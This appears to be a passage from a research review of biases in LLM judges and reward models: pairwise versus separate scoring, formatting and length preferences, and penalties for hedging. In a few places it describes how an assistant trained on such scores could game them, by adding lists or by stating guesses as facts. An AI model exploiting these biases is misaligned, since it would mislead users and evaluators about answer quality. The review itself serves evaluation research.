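A judge might flip less often when scoring because its scores are too coarse to reflect small changes of any kind. Suppose a judge's impression of response A is 6.2 on a seven-point scale and its impression of B is 5.8. Rounded to whole numbers, both score 6. An assertive tone raises B to 6.4, which still rounds to 6. In a direct comparison, though, A's lead of 0.4 becomes a deficit of 0.2, and the verdict flips. The tone affects the judge equally in both formats, but it changes only the result of the comparison. If B had gained the 0.6 points by adding a missing drug warning, the scores would not have reflected that improvement either.

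This objection applies to much of what Tripathi and colleagues found. They describe their scores as weighted averages, which would rarely be exactly equal for two different texts. They presumably rounded the scores, since 85% to 93% of those on equal pairs were identical. A judge that gave every response a 6 would have made no errors on those pairs and had a flip rate of zero on MT-Bench.

Their own results include a sign of low sensitivity. In a further experiment, they ranked the six MT-Bench models by a judge's verdicts, made the responses of the lowest-ranked models more assertive, and ranked them again. The rankings based on comparisons changed much more than those based on separate scores. But the rankings based on separate scores put GPT-4, the strongest of the six, near the bottom, so their stability is not much use.

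The experiment with broken formatting rules is harder to dismiss in this way. The scores there were sensitive enough to distinguish the better response, which still scored higher after the worse one became more assertive. But a formatting rule is easy to check against the text, so the result may not carry over to a fault like the missing bleeding warning in the medicine example, which a judge would miss without already knowing about the risk.

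*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested the sensitivity of scores more directly by having GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response alone and by comparing the two. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of pairs, but called a tie in only 3.9% when it compared them.

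In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference labels favored one response. When GPT-5 compared these responses, it chose a winner almost every time and was right in 78.5% of cases. If it had been inventing differences, it would have been right about half the time. Its accuracy was 66.3% for the smallest differences in quality and 94.1% for the largest. Many of the ties therefore hid differences that GPT-5 could detect.

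Landesberg counts a judgment as "right" when it agrees with the dataset's quality scores, which he takes as given. If those scores already favored polished responses, a judge could agree with them and still have a strong legibility bias. Landesberg also warns that comparing responses did not always help in stricter tests with four candidates per prompt.

### Noise and close pairs

Some verdicts flip without any restyling. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs 50 times each, with the order of the responses shuffled. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one. Many pairs always got the same verdict, but for one pair, 56% of the verdicts differed from the most common one, which was possible because some were ties.

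When the same judges scored the two responses separately, the scores differed by an average of only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that comparing responses can produce an apparent winner even when they differ little or not at all. But the responses were all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so the scores had little room to differ.

Tripathi and colleagues do not report a control in which they reworded the losing response without adding one of the three features. Some of their 35% may therefore come from close pairs where almost any change would have reversed the preference. Combining both orders should have removed much of the randomness that Yagubyan measured, but it wouldn't remove the effect of rewording.

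Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that flips on close pairs matter little for a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one text is stronger than another by Δ, the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts differ by

log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ.

A wrong verdict is strong evidence that the judge made an error when the two texts are three points apart, but when they are 0.1 points apart it is almost as likely as a right one and barely affects the fit.

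Six small judges, including GPT-5.4 mini, compared school texts and student essays that people had already rated. When the order changed, the weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, kept the same verdict on only 22% of the pairs of school texts, while GPT-5.4 nano kept it on 78%. Yet their rankings matched the human ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across all the judges, consistency on pairs that were far apart predicted how well a judge's ranking matched the human one much better than overall consistency did.

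As Brocai and Becker themselves point out, this reasoning implies that a judge that uses length to break near-ties but gets the clear cases right is better than one that ignores length in near-ties but gets the clear cases wrong. This is less reassuring for legibility bias, because errors caused by style don't cancel out across close pairs the way random errors do. If one model always sounds more assertive than its rivals, it wins every near-tie. The problem could be worse in training, where the candidates often come from a single model and may differ little in quality.

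### Results with newer judges

The two main studies used judge models from 2024 or earlier. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that comparing responses harms the judgments of better models less, but Tripathi and colleagues found no such trend with model size. More recent work on GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini examines accuracy and consistency but doesn't repeat the restyling experiment.

In the closest recent parallel, a study of speech called *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models that judge the quality of audio clips, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, they made a clip six decibels louder and changed nothing else. All five judges that could compare clips favored the louder one, on average 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Most of the scores given to each clip separately did not clearly favor the louder one. One judge gave the two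 clips identical scores but still favored the louder one when comparing them.

In another experiment, the clips expressed the same meaning in plainer or richer wording. The judges preferred the richer version 71% of the time when comparing the two, but did not consistently rate it higher when scoring each clip alone. Human listeners preferred it 55% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. Adding silence or repetition to the plainer clip did not make the judges prefer it, so they were not simply rewarding length.

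Huo and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that comparison makes a judge's biases more visible, whereas Jeong and colleagues argue that it amplifies them. If comparison creates or strengthens a preference, a developer can reduce the bias by scoring each response alone. But if comparison reveals a preference that is too weak to change a whole-number score, switching to scoring only hides the preference, which could reappear with finer scores. The control condition for PRePair supports amplification for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, while the identical scores for louder and quieter clips support the view that comparison makes an existing bias visible.

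Judges can also be biased when they score each response alone. When Huo and colleagues gave the judges recordings of the same sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, the emotion significantly affected the scores of four out of five judges.

### Evidence from human raters

When listeners in Huo and colleagues' study compared two versions of a speech clip, they also preferred the louder one, choosing it 61% of the time, slightly more often than the models did. But they did not score the clips separately, so this doesn't show whether comparing caused the preference.

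*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both pairwise comparisons and individual scores from people. Thirteen paid raters compared 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early assistant, and another 13 scored the same responses from 1 to 7. The researchers then turned the scores into preferences and checked whether they agreed with the direct comparisons.

The two formats gave different results on 59.4% of the pairs, usually because one produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. Ties were more common with scores (40.8%) than with comparisons (30.9%), but this difference was much smaller than for the LLM judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested.

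Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so some of the disagreement is unrelated to the format. Even among the people comparing responses, a fourth rater agreed with the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie called by just one side as half an agreement.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave denser responses higher scores when scoring each alone, but preferred accurate responses when comparing two. This would be evidence against the idea that comparison draws attention to surface features. But the clearest examples in the paper show the opposite.

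In one case, the instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that mentioned each of two people only once. One response was fairly short and broke some of the rules, and the other was a much longer story that broke more of them. Two of the three raters who compared the responses chose the story, and one of them called the shorter response "kind of boring in comparison". Raters who saw the story alone listed the rules it broke and gave it a 2, while the shorter response got a 4.

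The other example is a pair of descriptions of the video game series *Age of Empires*. All three raters who compared them chose the more detailed one. Raters who scored them separately gave the more detailed one a 4 and the other a 5, and one pointed out that the more detailed one "simply copies the input". Comparison and separate scoring also disagreed in a third example, but neither response was clearly denser.

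These cases support the view that comparison favors qualities that are easy to see, but they are weak evidence because there are few of them and Bansal and colleagues chose them as illustrations. Their larger sample of 1,800 comparisons shows no such pattern for length, as the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words. However, all the responses were short, so a preference for length had little chance to appear.

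*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) suggests an advantage of comparison. Five experts judged paintings both by comparing them and by scoring each alone, and on almost every aspect they agreed with one another more when comparing. The gain was largest for overall quality and smallest for the use of color. This fits the evaluability hypothesis, since overall quality is harder to place on a scale. As with stability, though, higher agreement does not guarantee that the judgments are more accurate.

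Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its scores, then used each to select the best of 64 responses to new prompts. When people compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model's choices won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's won 39.2%. When people scored the responses instead, the score-trained model came out slightly ahead. Each reward model did better when people used the format it was trained on, so neither evaluation can establish which model selects better responses.

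## Formatting and length

In controlled comparisons, reward models and most LLM judges prefer a structured answer to a plain one with much the same content, and people often do too. The evidence on length is more mixed. Raters usually favor the longer of two answers when their lengths differ naturally, but people and some LLM judges don't favor an answer that has been lengthened with padding.

A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer has more room for a warning, so a preference for formatted or longer answers is not in itself a bias. Most experiments separate appearance from content but don't test whether raters choose worse content because it looks better.

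In 2024, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting influenced both human and LLM judges (as recounted by Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adapted Chen and colleagues' method to test LLM judges with book citations, website references and quotes from famous people.

Lukassen and colleagues test padding the worse response and padding the better one, because a judge that rewards padding makes extra mistakes only in the first case, and a judge that punishes it only in the second. They also send each original prompt twice so they can subtract the verdicts that change by chance.

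### Rewriting an answer twice

A researcher can measure how much a reward model favors lists by having a language model turn a plain answer into a list and seeing how the score changes. This is better than comparing the average scores of answers with and without lists, which could mislead because answers with lists may also be longer or more complete. But the language model may make other changes when it rewrites the answer, such as correcting typos.

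Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting the answer twice:

1. A language model rewrites the original answer to add the feature.
2. It rewrites the new version to remove the feature again.
3. The researcher compares the scores of the two rewritten versions and ignores the original.

If the original already has the feature, the model removes it first and then restores it. Let Re(y, 1) be answer y rewritten to have the feature, and Re(y, 0) be y rewritten to lack it. For an original without the feature, the estimated effect is

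R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)),

where R is the reward model's score. The researcher then averages this difference over many answers.

In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the initial vowel affected the score. The vowel itself should have no effect. One misspelled review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an effect of zero.

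The method assumes that the unintended changes are the same on average in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under study. Corrected typos fit the first assumption well, but changes in content that accompany a change in length may not. A model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. These changes don't cancel, so the estimated effect of length would include the effect of the facts.

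Even so, when Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than simple averages suggested. They conclude that the "length bias" others had reported in reward models may be mainly an artifact of comparing answers that also differed in other ways.

Adding headings and lists can make a response longer, so *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits differences in length when it tests whether judges prefer attractive formatting.

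### Comparing models' preferences with people's

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to create pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. It tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

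For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, for a total of 1,500 human judgments. Paid online participants made most of them, but three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions were about research on language processing.

The first measure, *skew*, is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature:

Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δs_i > 0],

where N is the number of pairs and Δs_i is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The second measure, *miscalibration*, is how often the model disagrees with most of the human raters:

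Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δs_i > 0] − h_i|,

where h_i is 1 if the majority preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise.

A model can have the same overall skew as people and still differ from them on many individual pairs. The reward models, for example, ranked sycophantic responses higher about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the majority's on about 41% of those pairs.

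The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and they disagreed with people on about 15% of pairs. A model that always chose the structured version would have disagreed with people less, on about 10.5% of pairs, so the low disagreement rate isn't evidence that the reward models could tell when structure was useful.

People's preference for structure may also be somewhat inflated, because participants were told to "pay close attention to the content and formatting". In addition, the published rewriting instruction labeled as removing structure is identical to the one for sycophancy, which is to remove agreeable language. If this is more than a printing error, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

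The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while human raters preferred it only 33.7% of the time. But the published agreement rate implies that all three raters chose the same response in only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority. Three other raters might have reached different majorities on many of these pairs, so some of the miscalibration for length probably reflects noise in the human judgments.

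Lengthening the responses also changed their content and wording. In a published example, the short response is one sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a recommendation to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, but it also adds jargon, replacing "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification through resistance training".

The reward models disagreed with the human majority most often over jargon and vagueness. They differed on more than half of those pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random. People preferred the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, while the models preferred it 47.5% of the time, close to an even split.

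The vagueness pairs are better evidence of legibility bias than the structure pairs because they compare a response that only appears to have good content with one that does. The vague versions came from a language model told to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive" without giving enough detail about anything. The reward models preferred these versions about 61% of the time. In the published example, the researchers preferred a response with specific technical details, while the reward model preferred one that touched on eight broad topics. The vague response also has labeled headings, while the specific one is prose, so a preference for structure may explain part of the result.

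The correlation between a response having more of a feature and winning, averaged over all five features, was +0.36 when a reward model chose the winner and −0.12 when people did. People's preferences varied greatly by feature; they strongly favored structure and mostly rejected jargon.

### How a tilt in the labels can become a rule

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of two responses had a list format, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. This preference was moderate, but the trained models preferred the structured response in 89.5% of the controlled pairs.

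Some of this increase could come from the way a reward model turns probabilities into verdicts. Suppose that a model learned about structure from these labels alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a bonus of

log(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64 points.

The model has learned the tilt accurately. But if two responses are otherwise equal, the structured one scores 0.64 points higher and always wins, because skew depends only on which score is higher. If other differences between the responses change the gap at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the structured one wins about 90% of the time.

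The same thing can happen when developers train an assistant on the scores. If a list always raises the score, the assistant can score higher by using lists in nearly every response, even though raters chose the list only about two-thirds of the time. This is one reason developers may want to retrain a reward model on pairs in which the response with added formatting loses.

The 65.5% figure doesn't show that raters chose those responses because of the list format, since the structured responses may also have had better content. If so, a reward model that couldn't recognize the better content might learn to reward lists instead, because they are much easier to detect.

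This explanation works less well for jargon. When only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the reward models should choose jargon in about 64% of controlled pairs, but they chose it in 47.5%. The gap between the models and people seems to arise mainly because people disliked jargon more in the controlled pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may notice a feature more when little else differs between the responses.

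### Markdown and bold text

A smaller experiment found a much weaker human preference for formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared answers in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text, to plain prose with the same content. Two people judged 30 of these pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

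Soumik interprets the gap as evidence that the judges' preference is a bias and not a response to better readability. The human figure is uncertain, though, because it comes from only two people and 30 pairs. It is also far below the 89.5% for structure in Bharadwaj's study, which used different materials. Even an exact human figure wouldn't show whether a judge would overlook a missing drug warning in a well-formatted answer.

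Votes from a public comparison site cover a much wider range of answers, but with less experimental control. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes on French conversations from compar:IA, the French government's site. They added measures of the style differences between each pair of answers to the Bradley–Terry model, as some leaderboards do to adjust their rankings.

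The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning changed when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All estimates adjust for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

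The estimates shrink because longer answers tend to have more of every kind of formatting. In the last column, the estimate for lists is no longer clearly different from zero. The estimate for bold text is equivalent to raising the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%.

Varied vocabulary had a larger association (+16.8%) than bold text. Since voters can notice varied vocabulary only by reading, this is some evidence against their responding mostly to what they can see at a glance. But varied vocabulary is not the same as good content, and it may partly reflect names and technical terms.

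Bold text was also less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. With all the other features included, the association was +15.8% when people voted after one exchange and +3.1% when they voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on formatting once they know more about the two models. But users decide whether to continue, so the longer conversations may just involve different people or questions.

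Zilinskas and colleagues stress that it cannot be determined from the votes whether formatting influenced people directly or was more common in better answers. They call for an experiment that varies presentation while keeping the content fixed.

### When longer answers are better

Soumik also tested whether LLM judges can distinguish useful length from padding. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25 pairs, a complete answer was paired with a version cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that rewards only length should choose the longer answer in both sets, while a judge that rewards content should not prefer the padded one.

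Each preference score in this table is the share of verdicts favoring the padded or markdown version minus the share favoring the other. A score of zero means no overall preference.

| Judge | Preference for padding | Chose complete over cut answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
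| GPT-4o | −0.04 | At least 88% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 96% | +0.68 |

Three of the judges favored padding. GPT-4o and Claude did not, but they still recognized the complete answers, so they weren't just ignoring length or preferring short answers. Claude strongly preferred markdown, however, so a judge that doesn't favor padding can still favor formatting.

Outside experiments like this, longer answers are often better. In the human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output designed to be better was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. People chose it only 66.9% of the time, so a rater who always picked the longer output would have done much better. The researchers later reversed which output was longer in some of the pairs and had 12 annotators reconsider them. The researchers warn that rewriting an output to fit a word count may also change its quality, so the test can't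 separate the effect of length from that of quality.

The same difficulty affects a study of news summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four LLM judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then received each article with two summaries and chose between them. When comparing first drafts, the judges chose the longer summary about 74% of the time.

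Some of those longer summaries probably deserved to win. The models' instructions set a word limit of about a tenth of the article's length, but many drafts fell far short of it. The median first draft by GLM-4.5-Air, which took part in half of the pairings, was only 23% of the target length. A summary that short has to leave out a lot, and the judges' instructions did not favor brevity.

To reduce the differences in length, Zarei and colleagues used a procedure called Divide-Verify-Refine:

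1. They turn the length instruction into a word target that a program can check.
2. The program counts the words in a draft.
3. If the draft is more than 10% above or below the target, the model receives the word count and the size of the error, and revises the draft.
4. The program checks the new draft, and the process repeats until the length is acceptable or the model has made 100 attempts.

All but four of the 800 final summaries met the target. When the judges compared these summaries, the longer one won about 57% of the time. The winner was about one word longer than the loser on average, down from 13 or 14 words.

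The procedure removes most of the advantage of longer summaries, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage was unfair. A model that expands a very short summary to reach the target length can also cover more of the article. The drop from 74% to 57% could therefore mean that the judges were rewarding length, or that the summaries became more similar in coverage. Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments, and they acknowledge that the procedure checks only length and may change the content.

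The judges were also unreliable when the summaries were equally long. When they had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In a more careful procedure, the judges first analyzed each summary separately and could then call a tie on each criterion. Swapping the order still changed their verdicts in about 43% of pairs for coverage of important information, but in only 4% for fluency. A judge can assess fluency from the summary alone but has to compare the summary with the article to assess coverage.

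Another way to measure length bias is to use pairs with a known right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which tests judges of answers about images, defines it as

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right.

A judge that always chooses the longer answer scores 1, and a judge that is equally accurate whether the longer or the shorter answer is right scores 0, even if longer answers are right more often. The score therefore counts a preference for length only when it affects accuracy, but calculating it requires knowing which answer is right.

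The study also shows that judges can score well simply by favoring the answer that looks more informative. The judges were more than 65% accurate on a test set where that answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above chance.

When there is no known right answer, researchers can compare LLM judges with people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, found that GPT-4o mini favored longer responses 11.3 percentage points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini, favored longer responses about two points less than people did. But people are an imperfect standard, because they may have a length bias too.

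The French votes suggest that people's preference for length is partly a preference for completeness. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This would make sense if extra words often supply something missing from a short answer but add little to a long one. It could also mean that voters stop noticing length once both answers look substantial.

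### Charts, pages and signs of effort

People and LLM judges can respond to different visible features of the same work. In *DSArena*, users compared data-analysis reports on questions they had submitted themselves. Reports with more words won 68.3% of the time, but word count was no longer clearly associated with winning once the researchers controlled for which models were competing and eight other features, including running time and the numbers of figures and tables. Having one standard deviation more figures than the competing report was still associated with 68% higher odds of winning, and the same advantage in tables with 58% higher odds.

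The table shows how often people and the three LLM judges chose the report with more of a given feature, in the 500 pairs that both groups assessed.

| Feature | People | Average of three LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| Pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

Compared with people, the judges favored reports with more tool calls (actions such as running code) and files, and gave less weight to figures and pages. This could reflect the judges' greater concern with statistical justification. But many tool calls are also an easily spotted sign of effort, and running more code doesn't make an analysis correct.

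The gaps for figures and pages may be smaller than they appear. Across all 2,038 votes, people chose the report with more figures 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time. A random sample of 500 votes would rarely differ from the full set by as much as this one does, so the sample may have been unusual. For figures, people's rate in the full set is almost the same as the judges' rate in the sample.

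In 37 of the 500 pairs, the three judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. This suggests that people gave too much weight to the figures. However, the same judges had decided which report was more correct, so their votes were likely to match those decisions. An independent statistician would have to check the 37 pairs before anyone could count the people's choices as mistakes.

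## Hedges and confident tone

In the medicine example, the hedge is less likely to win response A votes than the other features that make it look good. LLM judges and reward models usually mark an answer down for "I'm not sure, but" when they assess correctness, even if the answer is right. Human raters seem to dislike hedges too, though the evidence is weaker. They also miss more errors when the tone is assertive. But caution can earn credit when a judge is looking for harmful or invented content.

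### What a hedge is worth

Hedges help people decide whether to rely on an answer, a choice that *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) studied with a trivia game. Players saw a question about a capital city and an AI agent's answer, then chose either to rely on the answer or to look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Half the answers were wrong.

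If the agent hedges only its wrong answers, a player can earn half a point per question on average. If it hedges every answer or none, the hedges carry no information, and a player who doesn't know the capitals averages zero. When the hedges matched the errors, players learned to use them and made the right choice 97% of the time.

A hedge is therefore useful when it marks the claims that are most likely to be wrong. Response A's "I can't be certain about your case, but" is a stock caveat, because it would fit almost any medical question. An example of a matched hedge is "Taking sertraline and ibuprofen together raises the risk of bleeding, but it's unclear how much a few doses raise it." Reward models also tend to favor vagueness, which differs from both kinds of hedge because a vague answer makes no claim specific enough to doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that research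 on hedging has not separated performed hesitancy from genuine uncertainty.

Raters can't easily separate them either, because language models' hedges don't reliably match the level of uncertainty. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged the estimates for each hedging phrase. In 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages for different phrases were close together, and the average for a given phrase changed from one set of questions to another. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, had nine models, including GPT-5.4, choose words to describe the uncertainty of simulated predictions. The models usually chose the same words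 for the same prediction, but the words were a poor guide to how uncertain it was.

### Adding doubt without changing the answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee et al., 2024) introduces EMBER, a test set for checking whether hedges affect LLM judges' decisions. Lee and colleagues took the 20 most common phrases for expressing confidence and the 20 most common for expressing doubt from Zhou and colleagues' collection of model responses. They had GPT-4o add one phrase to each answer, with instructions not to change the answer's meaning, and checked the results by hand.

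The pairwise part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Each answer can be plain, confident or hedged, which makes nine combinations. In one pair, the right answer is that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". The wrong answer is 500 milliseconds, "but I'm not completely certain". The judges saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer. The table shows how often they picked it.

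| Right answer | Wrong answer | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hedged | 94.1% | 90.4% | 95.5% | 94.9% | 96.2% |
| Confident | Hedged | 89.4% | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Plain | Confident | 84.1% | 81.7% | 90.4% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Plain | Plain | 77.0% | 77.3% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Confident | Confident | 78.6% | 79.2% | 86.8% | 92.2% | 92.8% |
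| Hedged | Hedged | 78.9% | 81.0% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Confident | Plain | 67.4% | 70.4% | 83.3% | 89.8% | 90.9% |
| Hedged | Confident | 52.2% | 63.4% | 75.8% | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| Hedged | Plain | 46.8% | 58.0% | 72.0% | 86.3% | 88.3% |

All five judges were most accurate when only the wrong answer had a hedge and least accurate when only the right answer had one. In the second case, Llama 3 8B did slightly worse than chance. A judge that ignored tone would have the same accuracy in every row. All the judges favored plain answers most, then confident ones, then hedged ones.

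Confident phrases also lost to plain answers, although the judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested often switched to a response after an assertive rewrite. Part of the penalty may be for awkward writing, since an inserted phrase such as "very confidently the same as" is clumsy, while a rewrite can sound natural throughout. Lee and colleagues did not test an inserted phrase unrelated to certainty, so their results can't rule this out. Awkwardness is a less likely reason for hedges to lose to confident phrases, because GPT-4o inserted both in the same way.

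The effect was smaller in the stronger judges, but the accuracy percentages exaggerate the improvement. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a hedge lowered an answer's score by about 1.4 points with Llama 3 8B and 0.6 points with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed partly because it already scored right answers far above wrong ones. Between two equally good answers, a penalty of 0.6 points would cut the hedged one's chance of winning from 50% to about 35%.

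Lee and colleagues found a large effect when they compared two models whose answers were closer in quality. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's plain answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8% of the time. A real assistant would not hedge every answer, but hedging only about a quarter of them at random would be enough to erase GPT-4o's lead.

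### Hedges in answers judged alone

The penalty also appears without a competing response. In the other part of EMBER, a judge sees a question, a reference answer and one response, and decides whether the response is correct. Adding hedges to correct responses written by GPT-4 lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 92.7% to 73.7%. The drop is larger than in the pairwise test, perhaps because one of the most common hedges was "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which a judge could take as a failure to answer.

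Lee and colleagues describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favored responses with added phrases, but their main table appears to swap this judge's results for correct and incorrect responses. In their breakdown by question set, GPT-4 Turbo also accepted fewer correct responses when they contained hedges.

They tried two remedies with Llama 3 70B, warning the judge that such phrases "may be deceiving" and having it reason step by step before its verdict. In the pairwise test, hedging only the right answer reduced accuracy by 16.5 percentage points with neither remedy, 14.2 with the warning, and 7.7 with reasoning. But when the judge assessed GPT-4's correct responses one at a time, reasoning increased the loss from 3.0 points to 13.6. Reasoning may have made the judge focus more on the expressed doubt.

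*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for job interviews. Seven LLMs scored interview answers one at a time on a five-point scale. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version, which had the same content but added phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. (The 25.6% in the paper's abstract appears to express the gap as a share of the lower score.) The LLMs also rejected the hedging candidates more often.

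When explaining their hiring decisions, six of the LLMs cited a lack of detail in 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with confident ones. The gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, tone affected the LLMs' assessments of the same content. The researchers cite evidence that women hedge slightly more than men in interviews, so penalizing hedged answers could be discriminatory, even though an employer might reasonably want staff who speak with confidence.

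### Reward models and wrong answers

Whether it is a mistake to penalize a hedge depends on whether the answer is right. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose that a reward model that is capable of the task should score answers in this order:

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

By this standard, a reward model may lower the score of a correct answer that expresses needless doubt, but it should never raise the score of a wrong answer because it expresses no doubt.

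All five reward models in the study gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge and the wrong one did not. Training an assistant on these scores would reward it for stating guesses as facts.

An older reward model seems to respond to tone even when there is no answer to judge. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, followed only by the opening words of a response, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. This is the same order as in EMBER.

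### How people respond to tone

The reward model's order of preference may come partly from its training data. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets of preferred and rejected responses that its developers had used. Responses with hedges won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than those with confident phrases. Plain responses did slightly better than confident ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty but have no particular liking for certainty.

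These figures don't establish that raters dislike the hedges themselves, because hedged responses may also be worse. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer multiple-choice questions, 32% of the answers with hedges were right, compared with 53% of those with confident phrases. A rater who couldn't check the answers would have good reason to prefer the confident ones. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, judging by its name, so its labels may not reflect human choices.

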